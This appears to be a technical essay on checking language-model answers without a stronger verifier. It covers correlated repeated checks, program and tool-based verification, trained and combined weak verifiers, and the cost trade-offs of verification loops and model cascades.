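Anyone using the most capable model there is has no stronger model to check its answers. They can still check each answer several times, hand part of the checking to a program, train a verifier for the task, or combine several weak verifiers. These remedies can lower the false positive rate, f, but most of them also reject more right answers, so the thing to watch is the likelihood ratio, t/f. (A loop that revises can also keep its best answer so far, which limits the damage if the verifier stays weak.)

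### Asking the same verifier again

The simplest remedy is to run the verifier several times on each answer and accept the answer only if it passes every time. Suppose that one check accepts 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If the checks are independent, requiring five passes accepts 0.6⁵, or 8%, of the wrong answers and 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the right ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 7.6. If 40% of the generator's answers are right, the accuracy of resampling until an answer passes rises from 50% to 84%, and the average number of answers drawn rises from 1.4 to 3.5.

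Now suppose half of the wrong answers always pass, and the other half pass each check 20% of the time. A single check still accepts 60% of wrong answers, so this verifier looks the same as the first one in an ordinary test. But f can't fall below 50%, no matter how many times we repeat the check.

Here is what several acceptance rules would do in the two cases. In both, false rejections are independent and 40% of the generator's answers are right.

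| Accept the answer if it passes | t | f, independent checks | Final accuracy | f, half always pass | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 99% | 68% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 92% | 34% | 65% | 50% | 55% |
| All 5 | 59% | 8% | 84% | 50% | 44% |

If the checks are independent, the strictest rule is by far the best, while a simple majority raises the false positive rate f because each check is more likely than not to accept a wrong answer. But if half of the wrong answers always pass, the strictest rule does worse than the other rules and worse than a single check. It rejects a third of the right answers that a single check would accept and catches few additional wrong ones.

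### How correlated checks lose their value

Real checks probably fall between these two cases. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the cases in between by giving every wrong answer its own chance of passing a check. Wrong answers that survive the first check tend to have a high chance of passing, so the second check catches a smaller share of the wrong answers that reach it, and the third a smaller share still.

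Han's main example starts with half of the answers right. The verifier accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means always the same.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers that pass, if independent | Wrong answers that pass, correlated | Precision, if independent | Precision, correlated |
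|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check catches 70% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second 49%, the fifth 26% and the tenth 14%. After five checks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. Doubling the number of checks eventually cuts errors only to about a third of their previous level, whereas independent checks would reduce them exponentially.

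If a share u of wrong answers always passes, precision has a ceiling. It can't rise above

p / (p + (1 − p)u),

which is 91% when half of the generator's answers are right and 10% of its wrong ones always pass.

All of this assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer. Han's second example drops that assumption. The verifier accepts 67% of right answers on average, and some right answers are much likelier to pass than others. These are the results if an answer has to pass every check:

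| Checks | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

The values of t and f come from applying Han's formulas. Precision peaks at five checks and then falls, because fewer right answers than wrong ones pass nearly every time. A formula that assumed the checks were independent would predict almost 100% precision at 20 checks.

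Han suggests that this reversal matters less in a loop that generates a new answer after each rejection, where false rejections would add time but not reduce precision. That is true only if the verifier is sound. Otherwise, as shown earlier, resampling accuracy depends on t/f, so a loop that required 20 passes would also do worse than one that required five.

### Measuring the overlap

The correlation is cheap to estimate. Collect some of the generator's own wrong answers, have the verifier judge each one twice, and calculate

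correlation = (share accepted both times − f²) / (f(1 − f)).

In Han's first example, the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on one check and 15.3% on both of two checks, so the correlation between the checks is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. The wrong answers need to come from the generator being used, because the aim is to learn whether the verifier misses that generator's errors.

Finding out whether some errors always pass takes many more verdicts. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of wrong answers and another that accepted those same answers 97% of the time. With unlimited verdicts, the first would level off at 91% precision and the second would approach 100%. The two were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer but easy to tell apart with 50.

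Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but some results on real data are consistent with it. In *DATUM* (Wang, 2026), GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, checked 585 answers to questions about maps by solving each question again without seeing the original reasoning. The reported rates imply that accepting an answer when one new solution matched it would accept about 32 of the 158 wrong answers and 361 of the 427 right ones. Requiring five new solutions to all match would reduce these numbers to about 24 and 343.

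If the five attempts had been independent, they would have accepted almost no wrong answers and only about 43% of the right ones. Instead, the share of wrong answers accepted (f) fell from 20% to 15%, and the share of right answers accepted (t) fell from 85% to 80%. The extra checks changed little because the model mostly repeated its answers, right or wrong.

Han advises measuring the correlation first and, if it is high, spending the money on a different kind of check, such as a program or a model from another family.

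### Replacing a judgment with a computation

Running code against tests, giving a puzzle to a solver and giving a formal proof to a proof checker all replace a model's judgment with a calculation. In a proof checker such as Lean, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from fixed rules, however the proof was produced. For the properties a program actually checks, f can be zero or close to it. t falls when the program rejects correct answers because it can't read them, can't handle them or compares them too strictly.

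A program can also catch errors that a model always misses. In the example where half of the wrong answers always pass, adding a program that catches four fifths of that half would lower the minimum possible f from 50% to 10%. Repeating the model's check could never bring f below 50%.

Arithmetic is the clearest case. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested small Llama models on verifying calculations with several three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, but letting it write and run code removed most of the decline. The full method discards any solution that fails a check with a tool, then has the small model score the rest and returns the best. This method let the 1-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter one on competition mathematics. However, the small verifier had learned from verifications written by a larger model,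 so the method did need a stronger verifier, but only during training.

A program can't confirm that it received the right problem. Wang mentions a case in which a proof checker accepted a valid proof of a statement that didn't match the intended problem, one of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The error was in the translation from ordinary language, which a language model often performs.

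### DATUM: recomputing answers about maps

Wang built DATUM to keep that translation separate from the checking. It works like this:

1. A language model turns the question into a formal goal, such as the distance from a hotel to the nearest fast food restaurant.
2. A language model also turns each claim in the reasoning into a formal statement, with the exact words it came from.
3. If the wording is ambiguous, DATUM makes one copy of the problem for each meaning in a fixed table.
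4. An ordinary program recomputes each claim, and the conclusion, from the map data. It also checks whether the confirmed steps lead to the conclusion.
5. DATUM accepts the answer, rejects it or leaves it undecided. A rejection comes with a report that names the first faulty step and suggests a fix.

One question asks for the direction of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue from the central station, with north, south, east and west as the options. The statue's compass bearing is 44°, just inside the northern sector, but the larger difference in coordinates is to the east. DATUM reports that "north" is correct by bearing but not by coordinates. The model judges disagreed about the answer, and none identified the ambiguity.

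GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the 585 answers. Wang compared DATUM with three ways of using a model as a judge: a plain request for a verdict, a prompt listing the kinds of error to look for, and a prompt to label every step. All four methods used GPT-6 Sol as their language model. GPT-4o then used DATUM's report or the judge's feedback to make one repair, and the same verifier checked the result.

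| Verifier | f | t | Wrong answers accepted at first check | Wrong answers accepted after repair | Wrong answers fixed, of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 35% | 82% | 55 | 22 | 72 |
| Judge with list of errors | 21% | 81% | 33 | 24 | 84 |
| Step-by-step judge | 17% | 78% | 27 | 19 | 83 |
| DATUM | 2.5% | 87% | 4 | 2 | 103 |

(The rates f and t come from the paper's counts and percentages, and treat undecided answers as not accepted. The paper itself calls an accepted wrong answer a "false negative".)

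DATUM accepted far fewer wrong answers than the judges without accepting fewer right ones. The repair round gave each verifier a second chance to accept a wrong answer, and the step-by-step judge accepted 19 more in addition to the 27 it had already accepted. DATUM accepted 100 answers after repair, of which 98 were right.

The comparison of repairs probably favours DATUM somewhat, because it seems to use the 124 wrong answers that DATUM had rejected. DATUM therefore had a relevant report for every one, whereas a judge may have accepted some of them.

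Judges can also find a real error and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Wang took 283 solutions with correct final answers and planted a mistake in one step of each, leaving the final answers unchanged. The step-by-step judge found 81% of the planted mistakes, compared with 90% for DATUM, but it also rejected 24% of the correct final answers. DATUM rejected none because it computes the conclusion separately.

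### How far the DATUM result carries

Even the model judges used GPT-6 Sol, a much newer and stronger model than the generator, GPT-4o, so the results don't show how DATUM would do on the newest model's own mistakes. All the verifiers in the main comparison also ran with hidden reasoning switched off. Switching it on reduced the share of wrong answers among those the plain judge accepted from 13.5% to 10.1%, but the share stayed at 7.5% for the step-by-step judge and 1.1% for DATUM.

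Most of DATUM's reliability seems to come from recomputing the answer. When Wang removed the check on whether the reasoning led to the conclusion, DATUM decided 82% of cases instead of 87%, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong didn't change. But if a program can compute the answer from the question and the map, we could return that answer without a refinement loop, though the paper doesn't test this simpler system. DATUM's repair reports would then matter mainly for teaching, for auditing a model's reasoning, or for questions where recomputation fails.

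DATUM left 78 of the 585 cases undecided. In 28, the language model produced no valid goal, and in 19, the program had no rule for that type of question, such as how to plan a trip. Another 18 were mostly matters of opinion, such as the best place to visit, so it is sensible to leave them undecided. The rest lacked a fact or depended on the meaning of a word.

The four wrong answers that DATUM accepted at the first check all came from faulty translation or corrupted data, not from the program's rules. DATUM decided only 67% of cases when Claude Sonnet 5.5 translated the question instead of GPT-6 Sol, but changing the model that translated the reasoning made almost no difference. DATUM also misses any ambiguity that isn't in the fixed table, so translation can still cause false positives even if the program is sound.

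Under strict comparison, with no tolerance for rounding, 39% of the answers DATUM rejected were right, compared with 7% in the full system.

### A tool-based verifier for mathematics

*AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for competition mathematics. The model decides what would show that an answer is right, then writes a short request that gives the context, the mathematical object and the result it needs. A second agent turns the request into a call to a tool for algebra, exhaustive search, exact arithmetic or constraint solving. The model reads the result and accepts or rejects the answer.

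For example, suppose a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. One person buys one chocolate bar and three vanilla bars, another buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The tool simplifies the difference between c + 3(c + 2) + 5c and 8c + 6 to c, which isn't zero, so the answer fails.

If the model keeps its answer after a rejection, the system revises the check instead. This is useful for handling false negatives, since the check may be wrong rather than the answer.

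Zou and colleagues tested 170 problems with seven model configurations, allowing three rounds. They compared the system with ProgCo, an older method that writes a checking program, and a version of ProgCo that can run Python. These rates cover the whole loop, not a single revision:

| Method | Wrong first answers that ended right | Right first answers that ended wrong | Average change in accuracy |
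|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% | +3.4 |
| ProgCo with Python | 12.2% | 4.2% | +4.7 |
| AMTFV | 18.4% | 2.8% | +8.8 |

The advantage over ProgCo with Python was 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.0). It came from both fixing more errors and changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the paper doesn't report t and f for the verdicts.

A generator's own reasoning can matter more than the verifier. With thinking mode off, AMTFV raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Flash, a DeepSeek V4 model, from 44.1% to 61.2%. Turning thinking mode on raised the accuracy of the model's first answers to 88.8%. AMTFV then added only 0.6 points, or one problem in 170, while most of the other methods lowered accuracy.

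A program-based check can share the solver's mistake. In one example, the task is to sum the fractional parts of aⁿ/97, where a and n both run from 1 to 96. The model got 4,608 by assuming that for each n, the remainders of aⁿ after division by 97 are the numbers 1 to 96 in some order, which add up to 4,656. This is false for many values of n. When n is 96, for instance, every remainder is 1, so they add up to only 96.

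Both versions of ProgCo kept the wrong answer. One wrote a suitable double loop but returned little more than a pass. The other tried to compute the fractions directly from enormous powers, where ordinary computer arithmetic loses precision. AMTFV had a tool compute the exact sum of the remainders, 439,312, which leads to the right answer, 4,529. A tool's check is therefore independent of the generator only if the request doesn't include the generator's assumption.

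### Training a verifier and checking its criticisms

Many proofs and arguments are hard to translate into a form that a program can check. A developer can instead train a model to verify them, but a model trained to find faults may invent some.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* uses meta-verification, a second check of whether the faults identified in a critique are real. According to the paper, this step greatly reduces invented faults.

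A small calculation shows how this can help. Take the earlier verifier, which rejects 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones on each check. Suppose that a second check confirms 90% of the valid criticisms and dismisses 80% of the invented ones, and that a rejection stands only if the second check confirms it. (For simplicity, every criticism of a wrong answer is valid here.)

| Rule | f | t | Final accuracy at p = 40% | Average draws |
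|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 60% | 90% | 50% | 1.4 |
| One check with criticisms confirmed | 64% | 98% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Five independent checks | 8% | 59% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Five, with criticisms confirmed | 11% | 90% | 85% | 2.3 |

Checking the criticisms slightly raises f, since it sometimes dismisses a real fault. But it prevents so many right answers from being rejected that the developer can use a much stricter acceptance rule. Here final accuracy is about the same, and the loop needs a third fewer draws. If the loop revises answers instead of resampling, having fewer false rejections also gives it fewer chances to damage a right answer.

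*DeepSeekMath-V2* also uses extra checking to create training data. It uses more verification compute to label hard-to-judge proofs automatically, then trains the verifier on those labels. The better verifier helps train the generator, which writes proofs that are harder to check, and the cycle repeats. This lets a developer improve a verifier without a stronger model, because many checks can judge a proof more reliably than one. The labels will still be wrong wherever all the checks make the same mistake, and training on them could make that mistake permanent.

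The generator also learns to look for problems in its own proof and fix them before submitting it. As with other reasoning training, this may leave fewer problems for a later self-check to find.

Special training isn't always necessary. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a loop that can use different existing models. Its instructions require the solver to declare at the start whether the solution is complete or partial. A partial solution must state only what the solver has rigorously proved. The solver must also state exactly each key lemma, meaning an intermediate result the proof depends on.

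These rules help before the verifier gives a verdict. A solver that can report a gap has less incentive to disguise it, so it should submit fewer wrong proofs as complete, although it can still mistake an incomplete proof for a complete one. Fewer wrong submissions would raise p, the share of submitted proofs that are right, even if f stays the same. Exact lemmas also give the verifier definite claims to test, which could lower f.

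Some systems check partial solutions as the model writes them, which gives the verifier many chances to be wrong. If it accepts each correct step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a correct 20-step solution only 67% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* observes that seemingly harmless errors in a step verifier can grow into complete failures during generation. Its algorithm, VGB, sometimes removes steps as well as adding them, with probabilities that depend on both the generator and the verifier. A step approved by mistake can therefore be removed later. The paper proves that this approach is more robust to verifier errors, and VGB outperformed standard methods in experiments on artificial and real language tasks.

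### Combining several weak verifiers

A developer may have no strong verifier but several weak ones, such as reward models, model judges and partial tests. Counting their votes equally wastes information if some are better than others.

Suppose that verifier A accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4, and each rejection from B or C multiplies them by 2/3. If A accepts and the other two reject, the combined effect is 4 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 1.8. The answer is now more likely to be right than before, though a majority vote would reject it.

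This calculation requires t and f for every verifier and assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. We can estimate the rates without knowing the right answers by measuring how often verifiers agree, but two verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree often and can look more accurate than they are. Wu and colleagues' stopping rule failed badly when similar estimates were wrong. Han also cites a panel of nine leading models from seven families whose combined votes carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

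*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a method that combines weak verifiers to choose among a generator's answers. The paper fits curves to accuracy as the number of answers grows. On college-level questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter model, the curves level off at about 84% for Weaver, 72% for majority voting, and 99% for the chance that at least one answer is right. If the curves are accurate, Weaver closes nearly half the gap between majority voting and always choosing a right answer when there is one.

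On a harder set of questions, however, the curve for a plain combination of the same kind levels off at 72%, slightly above Weaver's 69%. These figures are limits of fitted curves rather than measured scores, so the three-point difference means little, but it suggests that a more elaborate combination of verifiers won't always beat a simple one.

### Judgments that no program can check

Some work has no answer key, tests or formal rules to check it against. For example, the real measure of a research proposal is whether the research turns out to be useful, which may take years to find out. The best available standard is often the judgment of experts, who disagree with one another.

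*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussing the disagreements and keeping only strong preferences raised estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The benchmark then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92.

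The researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. If a judge is equally accurate whichever proposal is better, 60% accuracy means that its choice multiplies the odds that the chosen proposal is better by only 1.5, compared with about 3.3 for the researchers. Five independent judges of this quality would reach 68% by majority vote, but five copies of the same model probably wouldn't be independent.

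These numbers are rough, since each model's score has a margin of about 10 points and the estimate for researchers rises to 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are all among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A refinement loop also compares proposals that answer the same question when it decides whether a revision is better than the draft.

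Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, but 92 pairs are too few to say much about which models judge best.

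## When is a stronger verifier worth its cost?

A stronger verifier costs more per check, and because it accepts fewer wrong answers, it also makes the loop run for more rounds. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the price of an answer, the price of a check, the number of rounds, the cost of the delay and the loss when the loop returns a wrong answer. For each question,

total cost = rounds × (generation + verification) + cost of delay + chance of a wrong answer × loss from a wrong answer.

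Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express costs like these in dollars and add a price for giving no answer, which can happen when a loop reaches its round limit. They suggest that a hospital using a model to write medical notes might lose over $100 from a mistake but only $1 from a minute's delay. A shop might lose $1 from a mistake by its search engine, but even a tenth of a second's delay is costly because customers leave.

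The loss from a mistake is usually the hardest number to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson estimate a loss of $333 per error by multiplying a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a 1 in 1,500 chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true figure is presumably much higher.

### A worked example

Suppose a small model answers 40% of questions correctly, and each call costs 1 unit. Checking its own answer costs another unit, and it accepts 60% of its wrong answers. Having a strong model check the answer costs 5 units, and it accepts 10% of the wrong answers. Both models accept 90% of right answers, and the small model generates a new answer after each rejection. The strong model can also answer the question itself for 20 units, with 85% accuracy.

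The formula from Dorner and colleagues gives an average of 1.39 draws for self-checking, at 2 units each, and 2.38 draws for strong checking, at 6 units each. The last three columns add the expected loss from wrong answers.

| Method | Running cost | Accuracy | Total if an error costs 10 | Total if an error costs 25 | Total if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no check | 1 | 40% | 7 | 16 | 61 |
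| Self-check | 2.8 | 50% | 7.8 | 15.3 | 53 |
| Strong check | 14.3 | 86% | 15.7 | 17.9 | 29 |
| Strong model solves it | 20 | 85% | 21.5 | 23.8 | 35 |

The best policy is not to check at all when the penalty for accepting an error is below about 18 units. Self-checking is best from there to about 32 units, and strong checking is best above that.

The threshold of 32 units may be very little money. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a query to the best reasoning models of mid-2025 at 1 to 10 cents. If the strong model's 20-unit answer costs 5 cents, the threshold is 8 cents, and most mistakes in paid work probably cost more than that.

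The table leaves out delay. Strong checking makes an average of 4.8 calls, one after another, while direct solving makes one (though probably a longer one). The loop could generate several answers at once to save time, but any unneeded answers would add to the cost.

### Could the strong model just answer the question?

In this example, using the strong model to check answers is better than using it to solve the problem directly only because a check costs a quarter as much as an answer. At 2.38 draws per question, the two approaches have equal running costs when a check costs about 7.4 units. If a check costs more than that, having the strong model solve the problem is cheaper, with almost the same accuracy.

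The result is also sensitive to the strong model's accuracy at solving problems. If that accuracy were 90% instead of 85%, direct solving would be better whenever an error cost more than about 133 units.

The earlier mixture of easy and hard questions changes the result. The small model still averages 40%, but the loop now needs 4.3 draws per question because the hard questions, which the model solves only 5% of the time, take about seven draws each. Strong checking uses 25.7 units and gets 64% right, so it uses more units and is less accurate than a strong model that solves 85% of the same mixture for 20 units.

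A verifier that reasons at length can easily write more than the generator did. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) allowed its trained verifiers twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per check as the generator had per solution. If the strong model's check used as much as its own answer, 20 units, the loop in the example would use 50. When a verifier checks by solving the problem itself, the loop discards the answer it produces.

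Many studies of strong verifiers, including the one by Agrawal and colleagues, don't measure how well the verifier would answer the questions itself, so they can't show that verification was worth its cost.

The baseline doesn't apply when the verifier can't solve the problem. A set of unit tests can't write the program, and a small model trained to score solutions may be unable to produce one. Then the alternatives to the verifier are more samples, a better generator or no check.

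### What the checks cost in one experiment

Agrawal and colleagues reported in unusual detail how many tokens and how much time their checks took. The small generators first wrote four solutions to each problem, and the percentages below show how many tokens the checks added. Waiting times assume that the four solutions are generated in parallel and then checked. Net corrections are the number of wrong majority answers that the checks corrected, minus the number of right ones they made wrong.

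| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens: generator checks itself | 33% | 62% | 64% |
| Extra tokens: gpt-oss-120b, structured check | 44% | 83% | 100% |
| Extra tokens: gpt-oss-120b, free-form judging | 21% | 49% | 69% |
| Waiting time: no check | 6.5 s | 31.8 s | 31.4 s |
| Waiting time: structured check | 13.7 s | 72.9 s | 92.0 s |
| Waiting time: free-form judging | 10.0 s | 44.7 s | 73.0 s |
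| Extra tokens per net correction: structured | 20,600 | 64,100 | 216,000 |
| Extra tokens per net correction: free-form | 8,700 | 23,200 | 40,700 |

Free-form judging cost less than the structured check and was more accurate, so there is little reason to use the structured check unless someone needs its error labels. Self-checking is the worst value here, since it cost more than free-form judging on two of the three benchmarks and lowered accuracy on all three.

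These figures count verifier and generator tokens equally. If verifier tokens cost five times as much, free-form judging would add about 100%, 240% and 340% to the cost. But gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, about as many as the small generators have, so counting tokens equally may be a roughly fair measure of computation.

The system saves money by calling the verifier only when the four answers disagree. On GSM8K this skips 74% of problems, so the structured check adds 44% to the cost, whereas running it on every problem would add 168%. On JEEBench the system skips only 10% of problems, and 46% of the unanimous answers it accepts without checking are wrong.

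That weakness does no harm in this experiment because the system only chooses among existing answers, and when all four are identical and wrong, it has nothing better to choose. A refinement loop could have rejected the answer and tried again, so skipping the check would miss a chance to correct it. About 17 of the 135 wrong majority answers on GSM8K were unanimous, as were 36 of nearly 590 on JEEBench, so even in a loop, checking only after disagreement would reach most of the errors.

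The researchers didn't test whether using the same tokens to generate four more solutions would have helped more. Going from three solutions to four raised majority accuracy by only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points, so four more would probably have helped less than the verifier did.

### More answers or more checks?

Singhi and colleagues ran that comparison for a model that checks its own work. One method used the whole budget to generate solutions and took the most common answer. The other generated fewer solutions, had a trained copy of the same model check each one several times, and returned the solution with the highest average score.

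If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the cost is proportional to

S(1 + λV).

With 32 checks per solution and λ = 2, each checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, checking matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed 8 times as much compute, including the checks. Beating voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. The test had 128 problems, so that gain is about five problems at most.

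The pattern was the same for other models. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, needed 4 times the compute to match voting on a mathematics competition, and gained 2.5% with 16 times as much. Checking was most useful on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for high-school students, it was almost twice as accurate as voting but took 256 times the compute.

These results are evidence against running many self-checks when compute is limited. They are weaker evidence about using a stronger verifier, since the generator and verifier were the same size and the verifier learned from a stronger model only during training. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it can't choose among essays or proofs, and the alternative to checking is weaker for those tasks.

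When checking is worthwhile, compute should still go mostly towards generating solutions. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, the best allocation is therefore about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

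A check can also be much shorter. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to read a solution and produce a single score, with no written reasoning. They compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before each verdict. Both checked solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator on the 2025 AIME:

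| For 32 solutions | Computation (generation = 100%) | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing them | 100% | 1,434 s |
| Scoring them with the small verifier | 2% | 1.7 s |
| Checking each once with Heimdall | about 155% | – |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | about 310% | 3,424 s |

The small verifier was a poor judge when used alone. Returning the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a plain vote. But when each solution's vote counted in proportion to its score, accuracy rose to 68.8%. A verifier much weaker than the generator can therefore be worth using if it costs almost nothing and the system doesn't rely on it too much. (The contest has only 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain over voting is less than one problem, and the case for the small verifier also rests on smaller gains on other benchmarks.)

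Heimdall became the better choice once the budget exceeded roughly what it takes to write 35 solutions, because by then extra solutions added little. The paper's headline result, a 15.3-point advantage for the faster verifier, comes from a limit of 13.8 minutes. In that time, Heimdall can check only one or two solutions, while the faster method can compare 16. The result is fair for someone with that deadline, but it mostly measures the value of having more solutions.

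### Calling the strong verifier selectively

A system can also use the weak verifier to decide when to call the strong one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the weak verifier gives an accurate probability that an answer is right, the best rule has two thresholds. The system accepts answers whose probability is above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

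For example, suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 100 units, rejecting a right one costs 20, and a strong check costs 5. If an answer has a 97% chance of being right after the cheap check, accepting it has an expected cost of 3 units, so the strong check isn't worth its cost. At 80%, accepting has an expected cost of 20 and rejecting 16, so the strong check is worth its cost. This holds for any chance between 25%, where rejecting has an expected cost of 5, and 95%, where accepting does.

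A weaker verifier reduces calls to the strong verifier only when it can confidently place some answers near 0% or 100%. If it gave every answer a 60% chance of being correct, it could be exactly right on average, but every answer would still have to go to the strong verifier.

In practice, weak verifiers are rarely so well calibrated, so the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier. Without those audits, it could keep accepting bad answers without detecting them.

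| Task | Method | Accuracy | Strong checks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Sudoku puzzles | Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| | Selective | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| | Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Hardest MATH problems | Selective | 60% | 2 |
| | Strong check every time | 63.5% | 2.8 |

On Sudoku, the system skipped 46% of the strong checks and lost about one point of accuracy. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak check was less decisive, it skipped 29% and lost 3.5 points. Selective calling therefore saves the fewest strong checks on the problems where people are most likely to want a strong verifier.

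Kiyani and colleagues assume the strong verifier is always right. A real one adds its own false positives to those the weak verifier lets through. However, if the weak verifier can only reject answers and passes the rest to the strong verifier, no answer is returned without a strong check.

In the worked example, the self-check costs 1 unit per answer and saves an average of 1.4 units in strong checks by rejecting 28% of answers. Even a poor self-check therefore lowers the total cost if it rejects only answers that the strong verifier would also have rejected. In that case, the loop costs 13.3 units instead of 14.3, with the same 86% accuracy. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the loop costs 15.6 units because it rejects more correct answers, but accuracy rises to 90%.

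Another arrangement, called a cascade, uses the self-check to decide when a stronger model should *answer*. Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on hard mathematics problems. In each, a first model answered and estimated its chance of being right. If the estimate was too low, a stronger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, solved the problem instead. They also sent every problem straight to Qwen3-235B, a direct-solving baseline that other studies omit.

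If delay cost nothing, going straight to Qwen3-235B was generally better than using the cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. When delay cost $0.50 a minute, that threshold rose to $10, because the cascade often avoided a slow call. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that for meaningful work, people should typically use the most powerful model available and worry less about running costs.

The cascade with Llama-3.1-405B as its first model was an exception, beating Qwen3-235B alone even when a mistake cost up to $10,000. When mistakes are that expensive, running costs hardly matter, so the cascade must have made no more errors than Qwen3-235B. The paper attributes this to Llama's unusually good self-verification, although as a solver it did worse than a smaller Llama model. The test set had only 250 problems, so a handful of answers could account for the difference. Llama-3.1-405B also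 graded all the answers against the correct ones, which may have made its self-verification look slightly better than it was.

When a small model's answer is doubtful, it is sometimes best to leave the question unanswered instead of passing it to a larger model. Small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so a question that the small model has little chance of answering correctly may be too hard for the large one too. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) lets the earlier models in a cascade decline to answer, instead of only the last one. On average, this reduced costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, but unanswered questions rose by 4.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the unanswered questions must then be handled.

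### Small verifiers that learn from strong ones

If a strong verifier is too expensive to call every time, a developer can collect its judgments once and train a small model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Singhi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it write checks of a small model's solutions. They then trained the small model on only the checks with the right verdict. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

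*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) combined distillation with selective calling for agents that fix software issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 saw what each of about 30,000 possible actions did, from 6,000 points in successful fixes, and labelled them. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict those labels. While an agent works, the small model scores each action the agent proposes. The agent proposes alternatives for the small model to rank only if the score is low.

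These are the results for the MiniMax-M2.7 agent on SWE-Bench Verified:

| Method | Steps checked | Issues resolved | Cost relative to no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Agent ranks three actions at every step | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Agent chooses among three complete attempts | – | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Untrained small verifier, selective | 12.6% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| Trained small verifier, selective | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

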